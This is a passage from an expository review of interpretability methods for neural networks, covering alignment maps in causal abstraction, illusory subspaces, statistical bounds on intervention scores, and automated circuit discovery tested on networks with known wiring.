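Non-linear maps did not fit the algorithm that stores x₁ itself. IIA stayed around 50% on the trained equality network with all three kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it memorised them and reached over 99% IIA on those examples. It could not memorise the usual 1.28 million examples, and its IIA never exceeded 55%, even on the training set.

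The network's training had also made x₁ hard to recover. In a large sample of inputs, Sutter and colleagues found that the smallest distance between any two with the same values of L and R fell from 0.085 in the input to 0.0003 at the third layer. For pairs with different outputs, the smallest distance at that layer was 0.089. The activations were still all distinct, so the second assumption seemed to hold, but a map would need great precision to tell them apart. In practice, a test that uses non-linear maps can still reject an algorithm if the network has almost erased its variables.

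Testing on new names also separates trained from untrained networks. In the main language-model experiments, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used new names in the test set, they could no longer align the untrained 410M model. On the trained model, non-linear maps remained perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. This contrast is more informative than the map's failure to generalise, which is all they mention in their discussion. The perfect scores on the untrained model depended on names the map had already seen, much as a probe can solve a control task only for words in its training text.

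Testing on new inputs can rule out memorisation, but it does not detect a trivial map that computes the task's relation itself. The vectors in the equality task are random, so almost none of the test vectors appear in training, yet the map still achieved over 80% IIA on the untrained network. It could not have memorised these inputs and probably learned to compare the vectors itself.

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. They say the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs.

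Their most direct test used networks that they had trained to follow a known algorithm. The task was to compute

$$\big((x_1=x_2)\wedge(x_3=x_4)\big)\vee\big((x_3=x_4)\wedge(x_5=x_6)\big),$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The And-Or-And algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and then checks whether either is true. The And-Or algorithm checks whether x₃ equals x₄ and whether at least one of the other two pairs matches, then requires both. The two always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to keep the And-Or-And variables in specific neurons of its second layer, and another to do the same for And-Or. The table gives approximate IIA at that layer.

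| Network trained to follow | Map | And-Or-And | And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or linear | Perfect | 75% |
| And-Or-And | Non-linear | Almost no difference between the two | Almost no difference between the two |
| And-Or | Identity or linear | 65% | Perfect |
| And-Or | Non-linear | Perfect | Perfect |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, while the non-linear maps could not distinguish between them. This is strong evidence against unrestricted maps but weaker evidence for linear ones, because the researchers had given each variable its own neurons, which suits linear maps. A network with ordinary training might store its variables differently.

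### The case for linear maps

A rotation can only select directions. It cannot compare two vectors or determine whether two variables agree, so any non-linear step in the calculation has to take place in the network. Linear maps also match the first step of a typical layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In Pythia-410M, IIA followed the model's success on the task much more closely with a linear map than with the non-linear maps.

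This last result makes Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps, though they cannot formally justify the preference. They also found that linear IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so a linear map may itself compute part of the task. Other researchers have found above-chance scores when applying such methods to random networks.

The main objection is that networks may not store every variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers along a helix, and non-linear codes for sentence structure and sequences.

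A linear map can handle a circle alone by reserving the whole plane that contains it and swapping the day between inputs. But if the angle in that plane gave the day and the distance from the centre gave the model's certainty about it, no linear map could swap the day and leave the certainty unchanged. Linear DAS might then give a low score to a variable that the network does use.

Restricting φ to linear maps can thus hide real dependencies, while removing the restriction produces false ones. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise a trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy. They know of no principled way to set that trade-off.

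Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, and reporting both scores on new inputs, partly addresses this problem. For Pythia-410M with new names, this comparison would show a large gap. However, the activations of one network may be easier for the map to use, which is also a weakness of comparing probes across networks.

### Subspaces that work through dormant pathways

Linear maps can also produce false edges. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens in a network with three hidden units. In a version of their example, the units and the output are

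h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only h₃ carries x to the output. Nothing downstream takes h₁ as input, so it is disconnected. The output depends on h₂, but h₂ is zero for every input, so it is dormant.

Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 3. The base gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. The intervention changes only the base's position along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, setting it to the source's position. The two inputs differ along this direction because they differ in h₁, and the change adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂. The activations become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the source's output.

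The effect on the output comes entirely from h₂, a dormant unit that ordinary inputs never activate, while the information about x comes from the disconnected unit. h₃ has not changed. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction carries x to the output.

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves h₂, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would have been evidence against the illusion. The second is to compare how much real inputs vary along the two parts of the direction. In the example, they vary along h₁ but not h₂.

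Another useful comparison is to replace both h₁ and h₂ completely. This gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, even though it replaces everything the smaller swap changed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to this pattern in Makelov and colleagues' results on indirect object identification. Swapping along an illusory direction in one feedforward layer reduced the difference between the model's scores for the two names by 46.7%, compared with −8% for replacing the whole layer. But a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than replacing all the activations at its location, so this pattern alone does not prove an illusion.

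Checking the size of the change does not help much either, because a small change can still activate a dormant unit. A swap along one direction never moves the activations further than the distance between the two inputs' activations. In the example, the swap moves them by about 1.4, compared with 2.8 between the base and the source.

Wu and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind DAS, replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention and depend on the definition of causality. In the three-unit network, changing the direction changes the output. The causal claim is true if it means only that, but false if it means that the network uses this direction to process ordinary inputs.

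In a real network, a unit that is dormant on the tested inputs could be active on others, perhaps as a backup. The intervention would then have revealed a pathway that the network uses, but only on untested inputs.

The proof of Sutter and colleagues' theorem is an extreme case of the same problem, because it converts every mixed code into activations that no real input produces. Requiring swapped activations to resemble natural ones would therefore block the construction, but researchers would still have to define what counts as resemblance.

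### Finding the inputs on which an alignment holds

An intermediate IIA is ambiguous even with a linear map. A score of 78% could mean that the alignment is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish these two cases.

The method keeps only the inputs that the network answers correctly and finds a candidate alignment, for example with DAS. It then builds a graph whose nodes are inputs, linking two inputs if swaps in both directions give the answers the algorithm predicts. Next, it searches for a large group, or bucket, in which at least about 98% of the pairs are linked. Finally, it trains a classifier to predict an input's bucket from its features. If the classifier works on new inputs, the division is probably not an accident of the sample.

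Their main example is a GPT-2-small model that they trained to compute (o₁ ∧ o₂) ∨ o₃. Each variable records whether two tokens are equal or different, and each is true half the time. The model was correct on 99.7% of test inputs. At one position in layer 7, DAS found an apparent encoding of the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. Li and colleagues then grouped the inputs into buckets, which differed in whether o₁ ∧ o₂ was true. Swaps within a bucket usually worked, but swaps between buckets often failed.

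A simple explanation is that this position carries only o₃. If so, and if the three variables are independent, we can calculate the expected IIA.

| Value of o₁ ∧ o₂ | Share of pairs | Expected IIA |
|---|---|---|
| False in both inputs | 9/16 | 100% |
| True in both inputs | 1/16 | 100% |
| Different in the two inputs | 6/16 | 50% |
| All pairs | 1 | 81% |

The total is close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. When o₁ ∧ o₂ is false, the answer is o₃, so an encoding of o₃ looks like an encoding of the answer.

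The calculation also shows that a high score within a bucket can be uninformative. If o₁ ∧ o₂ is true in both inputs, the answer is true before and after the swap, so any intervention that left the output unchanged would score 100%, wherever the network stored the answer.

Li and colleagues then added o₁ ∧ o₂ to the algorithm as a separate variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at another position and an imperfect one in an earlier layer. When they examined the imperfect alignment in the same way, they found another variable, o₁. They recovered the full set of steps by repeating this procedure, starting from a hypothesis that contained only the answer.

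This makes a failed alignment useful, but if a flexible map gets every swap right, all the inputs belong to one bucket and there is nothing to examine. An untrained Pythia model with a perfect alignment map could therefore look like a complete success.

### Confidence bounds for a score

IIA is also estimated from a limited number of swaps. A researcher may check the score several times during an experiment and stop when it looks good, or concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for either practice. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that account for both.

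The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The true score is the average over all of them. For a score between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval from n independent tests has a margin of error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 2,000 tests and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.030. This is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. To allow a check after every test, Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible stopping points, giving test n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). The shares add up to δ, and the margin at 2,000 tests rises to 0.070.

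A second method gives much narrower intervals when the results vary little. It models a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that swaps succeed more than 90% of the time. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 5%, so reaching 20 at any point is grounds for rejecting that rate. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough to reject 90% and every lower rate.

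Asiaee tested both methods on circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2-small, measuring how much normal behaviour returned when only a circuit's activations were restored. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.070 with the first method and 0.005 with the betting method. In simulations with repeated checking, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up. The lowest figure would be slightly below the 95% used in the main experiments.

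Researchers can also target tests at likely failures without distorting the result, as long as they reweight those tests. If one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the target distribution but 30% of the tests, each of those tests counts for a third as much. Asiaee mixes the targeted tests with ordinary ones so that no single test gets a very large weight. Targeting helps to find failures, but confirming a high score can take more tests, in one case 131 instead of 64.

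The score can depend heavily on which interventions the claim covers. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. The simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Neither figure therefore measures the simplified network's fidelity in general.

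Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from establishing that it measures the right thing, and claims to solve only the first problem. The untrained Pythia models show why the second problem remains unsolved. If an alignment map gets every swap right, the betting method would confirm an IIA above 90% within about 65 tests, whether or not the model had learned anything. That bound would be correct for sentences with familiar names, but a claim that also covered new names would not hold for the same map on the untrained 410M model.

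## Circuit search tested on networks with known wiring

Researchers can check whether a method measures the right thing by running it on a network whose wiring they already know. This is especially useful for automated circuit search, which keeps or deletes thousands of connections that nobody examines individually. Circuit search looks for a small part of the network that still produces a given behaviour and, unlike causal abstraction, needs no hypothesised algorithm.

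### Deleting one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), an algorithm for a search that researchers had previously done by hand. It searches for circuits in a graph of the network, whose nodes are usually attention heads and feedforward layers. Because the nodes share the residual stream, nearly every node has an edge to all the nodes in later layers. GPT-2-small has about 32,000 such edges.

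The researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour and, for each one, a similar prompt that does not. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2-small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The second prompt changes the starting year to one ending in 01, which no longer rules out low numbers.

ACDC starts with the complete graph and works back from the output to the input. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one by one, replacing each edge's signal with the one from the second prompt. After each replacement, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the network's predictions are from those of the intact network. If the replacement increases this divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge by leaving the replacement signal in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise, it restores the original signal.

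Let G be the intact network and H the current graph, with |H| edges. The rule is equivalent to deleting an edge whenever this lowers

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)+\tau|H|,$$

because each deletion saves τ and adds whatever divergence it causes. ACDC is therefore a greedy search on output error plus a fixed charge per edge. BIC also charges for each edge, but the size of the sample determines its charge, whereas the researcher chooses τ.

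Suppose three edges, P, Q and R, lead into the output, and P and Q carry nearly the same information. The table gives an invented error value for every set of deleted edges.

| Edges deleted | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| P | 0.02 |
| Q | 0.03 |
| R | 0.10 |
| P and R | 0.12 |
| Q and R | 0.13 |
| P and Q | 0.90 |
| All three | 1.00 |

With τ = 0.05, ACDC tests P first and deletes it, because the error rises by only 0.02. It then keeps Q, because deleting it would add 0.88, and R, because deleting it would add 0.10. The circuit of Q and R scores 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the complete graph. With τ = 0.15, the first two decisions are the same, but ACDC also deletes R, because the 0.10 increase is now less than τ. Only Q is left, with a score of 0.27.

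The order of the tests also matters. If ACDC tests Q before P at the lower threshold, it deletes Q and returns P and R, with a slightly worse score of 0.13. It makes only one pass, so it never tries the better circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one experiment.

Testing edges in sequence has an advantage over scoring each edge separately in the intact network. Scored separately, edges P and Q both look unimportant, so a cut-off of 0.05 would remove both and raise the error to 0.90. ACDC tests Q after deleting P, so it keeps Q.

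### Comparison with circuits found by hand

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, which included all five types of component in the circuit researchers had earlier found by hand. All 68 edges were already in that circuit. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two pruning methods on five tasks with published circuits. ACDC was better than both methods at separating the edges in those circuits from other edges on three tasks, but it did poorly in some settings. The results depended heavily on the second set of prompts and on how the researchers measured the output.

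ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the behaviour, such as attention heads that lower the correct name's score in indirect object identification. It did not find these heads when it measured the gap between the two names' scores. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it found them only when the threshold was very small.

To check for false circuits, Conmy and colleagues ran all three methods on networks with reset weights, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence. Every method reproduced the trained network better than the reset one. But the two pruning methods could also partly fit the reset network, which suggests that they are more likely than the third to find circuits that do not exist.

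Circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for testing a search method. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones, so if ACDC finds a different circuit, we cannot tell which of the two is wrong.

### Compiled and trained answer keys

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and the program determines which edges the calculation needs. Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr networks, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x.

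When the circuit is known, researchers can measure a search's true positive rate, which is the share of real edges it finds, and its false positive rate, which is the share of absent edges it includes. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible edges, 20 of them real, and a search returns 30 edges, 15 of them real. Its true positive rate is 15/20, or 75%. Its false positive rate is only 15/980, or about 1.5%, even though half the edges it returned are false.

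Many methods score every edge instead of returning one circuit. Researchers then evaluate the scores with AUROC, the probability that a random real edge scores higher than a random absent one. AUROC can be high even when the resulting circuit is poor. For example, in a network with 20 real edges and 980 absent ones, if 20 absent edges scored highest and the 20 real edges came next, AUROC would be 960/980, or 0.98, but a circuit made of the top 20 edges would contain no real edges.

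ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it replaced signals with zeros. It did poorly on both when it used signals from other inputs, probably because some real edges carry the same signal on the original and replacement inputs. For example, a network needs each token's position to reverse a sequence, and the positions are the same in any two sequences of equal length. Replacing that signal changes nothing, so ACDC deletes the edge.

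Replacing a signal with zeros tests whether the calculation needs the signal at all, while replacing it with the signal from a second input tests whether the calculation needs the part that differs between the inputs. Zeros suit compiled networks because unused parts contribute nothing to the answer. In an ordinary network, zeros can create the unnatural states described earlier, so Conmy and colleagues generally preferred signals from other inputs, although they used zeros for their perfect result on Tracr.

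InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, uses networks trained to contain a given circuit. Because these networks' weights come from training, they should resemble those of ordinary networks more closely than compiled weights do. But the designers still choose the circuit, and it may lack the backup pathways that ordinary training can produce.

### Faster searches and the 2025 benchmark

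*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared search methods on one network with a known circuit, modelled on InterpBench, and on four ordinary language models. It did not include ACDC. The most similar method it tested was exact edge patching, which replaces the signal on each edge separately and records the effect. This takes at least one run per edge, so it is too slow for the larger models.

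Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each edge's signal by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that signal. The estimate can be wrong if the response isn't linear. For example, if the output stays at 0 until a signal s reaches 1 and then equals s − 1, changing s from 0 to 3 raises the output by 2. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

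EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two states. In the example, the gradients at s = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 average 0.8, which gives an estimate of 2.4. One version interpolates between the two inputs, and another interpolates between the activations inside the network.

For ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the normal behaviour that a circuit recovers:

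$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here m is the model's preference for the original answer over the answer to the second prompt, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every edge replaced. They plotted f against circuit size for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The area between this curve and 1 is the circuit–model distance (CMD), and a lower CMD is better. A second measure uses the area under the curve and gives higher scores to circuits that improve performance.

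The next table shows AUROC on the known circuit and CMD for indirect object identification (IOI) and multiple-choice questions. The last two rows come from a later competition on the same benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2-small, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
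|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, signals from a second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP-IG, between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Hybrid ensemble | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
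| Filtering by stable sign | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG between inputs is the best method on average, with several others close behind. The learned mask balances output error against the number of edges, as ACDC does. Unlike ACDC, it adjusts all the edges together, but it was still not the best method.

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask. Filtering by stable sign resamples the training prompts and discards edges that help the behaviour in some samples but harm it in others. It also fixes the share of helpful edges in the circuit and chooses the edges by formal optimisation. These entries matched or slightly beat the earlier methods in most of the tests their teams attempted. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, filtering had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for simple EAP. Arad and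 colleagues find no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure.

A low CMD is also weak evidence that a method finds good very small circuits, because the curve is plotted against the actual share of edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, as good as the best results in the table. ACDC's circuit for the Greater-Than task contained about 0.2% of the edges, a size at which this method would recover nothing.

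### Does success on known wiring carry over?

The comparison gives little reason to assume that methods that do well on the known circuit also do well on GPT-2-small. Exact edge patching had the lowest AUROC in the table on the known circuit but tied for the best CMD on GPT-2-small. EAP with average signals had the second-highest AUROC but was far behind on GPT-2-small. The comparison includes only one known circuit, and random scores got an AUROC of 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5. Small differences in AUROC therefore mean little, but the difference between 0.28 and 0.73 is harder to dismiss.

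Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. AUROC measures whether a method finds the planted edges, while CMD measures whether the chosen edges reproduce the output when signals from a second prompt replace those on all other edges. Methods that use those same replacement signals during the search have an advantage on CMD. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, and point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

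The benchmark's other set of tests covers methods for aligning network activations with the variables of an algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best in the original comparison, while SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. In the later competition, adding a non-linear function to the search raised average interchange intervention accuracy from 75% to 84% for one variable in Llama-3.1 8B, the continent of a city. Arad and colleagues warn that such gains need further controls, because non-linear maps can find variables that the model does not use.

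### Three tests of a finished circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed a statistical test for each of three properties that an ideal circuit should have. None of the tests requires knowing the true circuit.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit preserves the behaviour by comparing its score with the full network's on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher about half the time, and the circuit passes if it scores higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The sizes of the differences don't affect the result. A circuit that always scored 0.001 lower would fail, whereas one that was much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half would pass.

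The independence test checks whether the rest of the network is dispensable by removing the circuit and scoring what remains. If the circuit alone performs the task, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full network's score. The test compares the measured dependence between the two scores with the dependence after random shuffling.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Removing even an irrelevant edge can change the score a little, so Shi and colleagues measured how large such changes usually are. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times depending on the circuit. Removing an edge from the original circuit should change the score more than removing at least 90% of these irrelevant edges does. A circuit fails if there is statistical evidence that any of its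 edges does not meet this threshold, after correcting for the number of edges tested.

The tests covered two Tracr circuits and four published circuits from trained transformers. The Induction task is to continue a repeated sequence, and the Docstring task is to predict the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Preserves the behaviour | Rest is dispensable | Every edge needed |
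|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction of x | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The planted circuits passed every test, which is some evidence that the tests do not reject good circuits. This result also shows how much cleaner compiled networks are than trained ones. The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2-small, while Induction and Docstring came from small toy models.

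Failing a test is stronger evidence against a circuit than passing is in its favour. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit is ideal, so almost any circuit would pass if there were too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

A circuit that fails these tests can still reproduce the full network better than random circuits do. Shi and colleagues also compared each published circuit with 100 random ones of various sizes. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits reproduced the full network better than random circuits containing 90% of its edges. The Induction and Docstring circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30% of its edges.

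Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the published Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth from the published IOI circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits reproduced the full network. Some of the edges that ACDC seemed to miss in these hand-found circuits may therefore never have been necessary.

In removal tests on IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the signals on every edge with those from a second prompt unexpectedly disturbed the output less than replacing only those in the circuit. This is probably because replacing every signal amounts to running the network normally on the second prompt, while replacing only the circuit's signals mixes the two prompts in a way that no real input does. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros instead. A large effect from removing a circuit is therefore poor evidence by itself of the circuit's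 quality.

### Components that back each other up

Redundancy makes the three tests conflict. Suppose P and Q in the earlier example were exact copies. A circuit with Q and R would fail the independence test, because P would preserve the behaviour after the circuit was removed. Adding P would fix that, but the larger circuit would fail the minimality test, because removing either copy alone would change nothing. No circuit could pass both tests, even though the network's wiring is simple.

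An obvious remedy is to remove components in pairs. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) used paired lesions to draw a graph of dependencies in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify pictures of clothing, and pruned 90% of its weights. They divided the neurons into ten modules with strong internal connections. Each node in the graph was the part of a module that lay within one layer.

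The researchers first disabled each part on its own. To count as important, a part had to contain at least 5% of its layer's neurons, and disabling it had to lower accuracy by more than one percentage point. The drop also had to be larger than the drop from disabling any of 100 random sets of the same number of neurons in the same layer.

They then disabled pairs of important parts in different layers. Let ℓ(X) be the loss of accuracy from disabling X, and ℓ(X ∪ Y) the loss from disabling both X and Y. The extra damage from Y is

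$$\delta(Y,X)=\ell(X\cup Y)-\ell(X).$$

Filan and colleagues counted part Y as important given part X if disabling both did over one point more damage than disabling X alone, and more damage than disabling X with any of 50 random sets the size of Y. If either part was unimportant given the other, they drew an edge from the earlier part to the later one.

For example, suppose disabling X lowers performance by 10 points, disabling Y lowers it by 8, and disabling both lowers it by 10.4. With X already disabled, disabling Y lowers performance by only another 0.4 points. Filan and colleagues would infer that the information reaching Y comes from X. They call the reasoning behind this rule a conjecture, and they later replaced the paper with two others.

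This design cannot find backups. If two parts do the same job, neither would count as important alone, so the pair would never reach the second stage. The rule could also draw a false edge between two parts that never exchange information if the output needs both, because losing one already destroys the result and losing the other has no further effect.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) tested paired removal on networks with planted relations. Each network had 24 components and took 12 random numbers as input. Three components were critical, six formed redundant pairs, and six formed synergistic pairs, which contribute only while both members work. Another four formed two pairs, each with a working component and a spare that could replace it. The other five had little or no effect.

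The cost c of a removal was the average squared change in the network's output probability, divided by the normal variance of that probability. Tomaszewski compared the cost of removing two components together with the sum of their separate costs:

$$J_{ij}=c(i,j)-c(i)-c(j).$$

The table shows idealised values for a few relations, with invented costs.

| Relation between i and j | Remove i | Remove j | Remove both | J |
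|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Synergistic: both are needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Chain: i acts only through j, and j depends only on i | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Separate effects that add up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

An automated procedure with no access to the planted roles removed every component once and tested a limited selection of pairs. A model then learned to predict the effects of removals that the procedure had not tried. These untried removals included at least one redundant pair and one synergistic pair for each network.

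The procedure recovered the redundant pairs well and identified the replaceable components, but it did not reliably recover the synergistic pairs, even though the idealised values of J are equally large for both kinds of pair. One possible reason is that the output is a probability, so it cannot keep changing by the same amount with each removal. Two unrelated removals that each have a large effect may therefore do less damage together than the sum of their separate effects, which would give them a negative J, like a synergistic pair.

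Across 30 new networks, increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56, out of a possible 276, reduced the average error in predicting the effects of untried removals from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.629 to 0.883. As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs. This raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictions depended on the actual relations between components.

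The critical components were much easier to find. Removing components one at a time was enough, and so was ranking them by weight size or by gradients. Paired tests were useful mainly for finding relations that these simpler methods could not show.

The experiment covered only redundancy between two components. If three copies do the same job, removing any two still changes nothing. Larger networks also have too many pairs to test them all. The 32,000 edges of GPT-2-small form about 512 million pairs, so a search would have to choose which ones to test and could miss the backups if it chose poorly.

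### Several circuits that pass

Even an exhaustive search can fail to give a unique answer. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues enumerated circuits and algorithms in networks small enough to search completely, and found many that passed the same tests. A better search method cannot solve this, because the tests do not single out one answer.

One reply is that a network can have several valid descriptions, none of them spurious. In the three-edge example, the circuit with Q and R reproduces the output with an error of 0.02, and the circuit with P and R does so with an error of 0.03. If a researcher claims only that each circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, both claims are true.

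Even with this reply, the stronger claim that Q and R are the mechanism and P plays no part is false. If it were true, deleting Q and R would destroy the behaviour, but the error is only 0.13 because P remains. The corresponding claim about P and R fails the same test. The network can use either P or Q, and a researcher can discover this only by deleting both.

To claim that a network runs one algorithm and not another, a researcher needs an intervention on which the two algorithms' predictions differ. Sutter and colleagues, for example, needed interventions with simple maps to tell And-Or from And-Or-And. If two algorithms agree on every available intervention, a researcher can use either to predict the results of those interventions.
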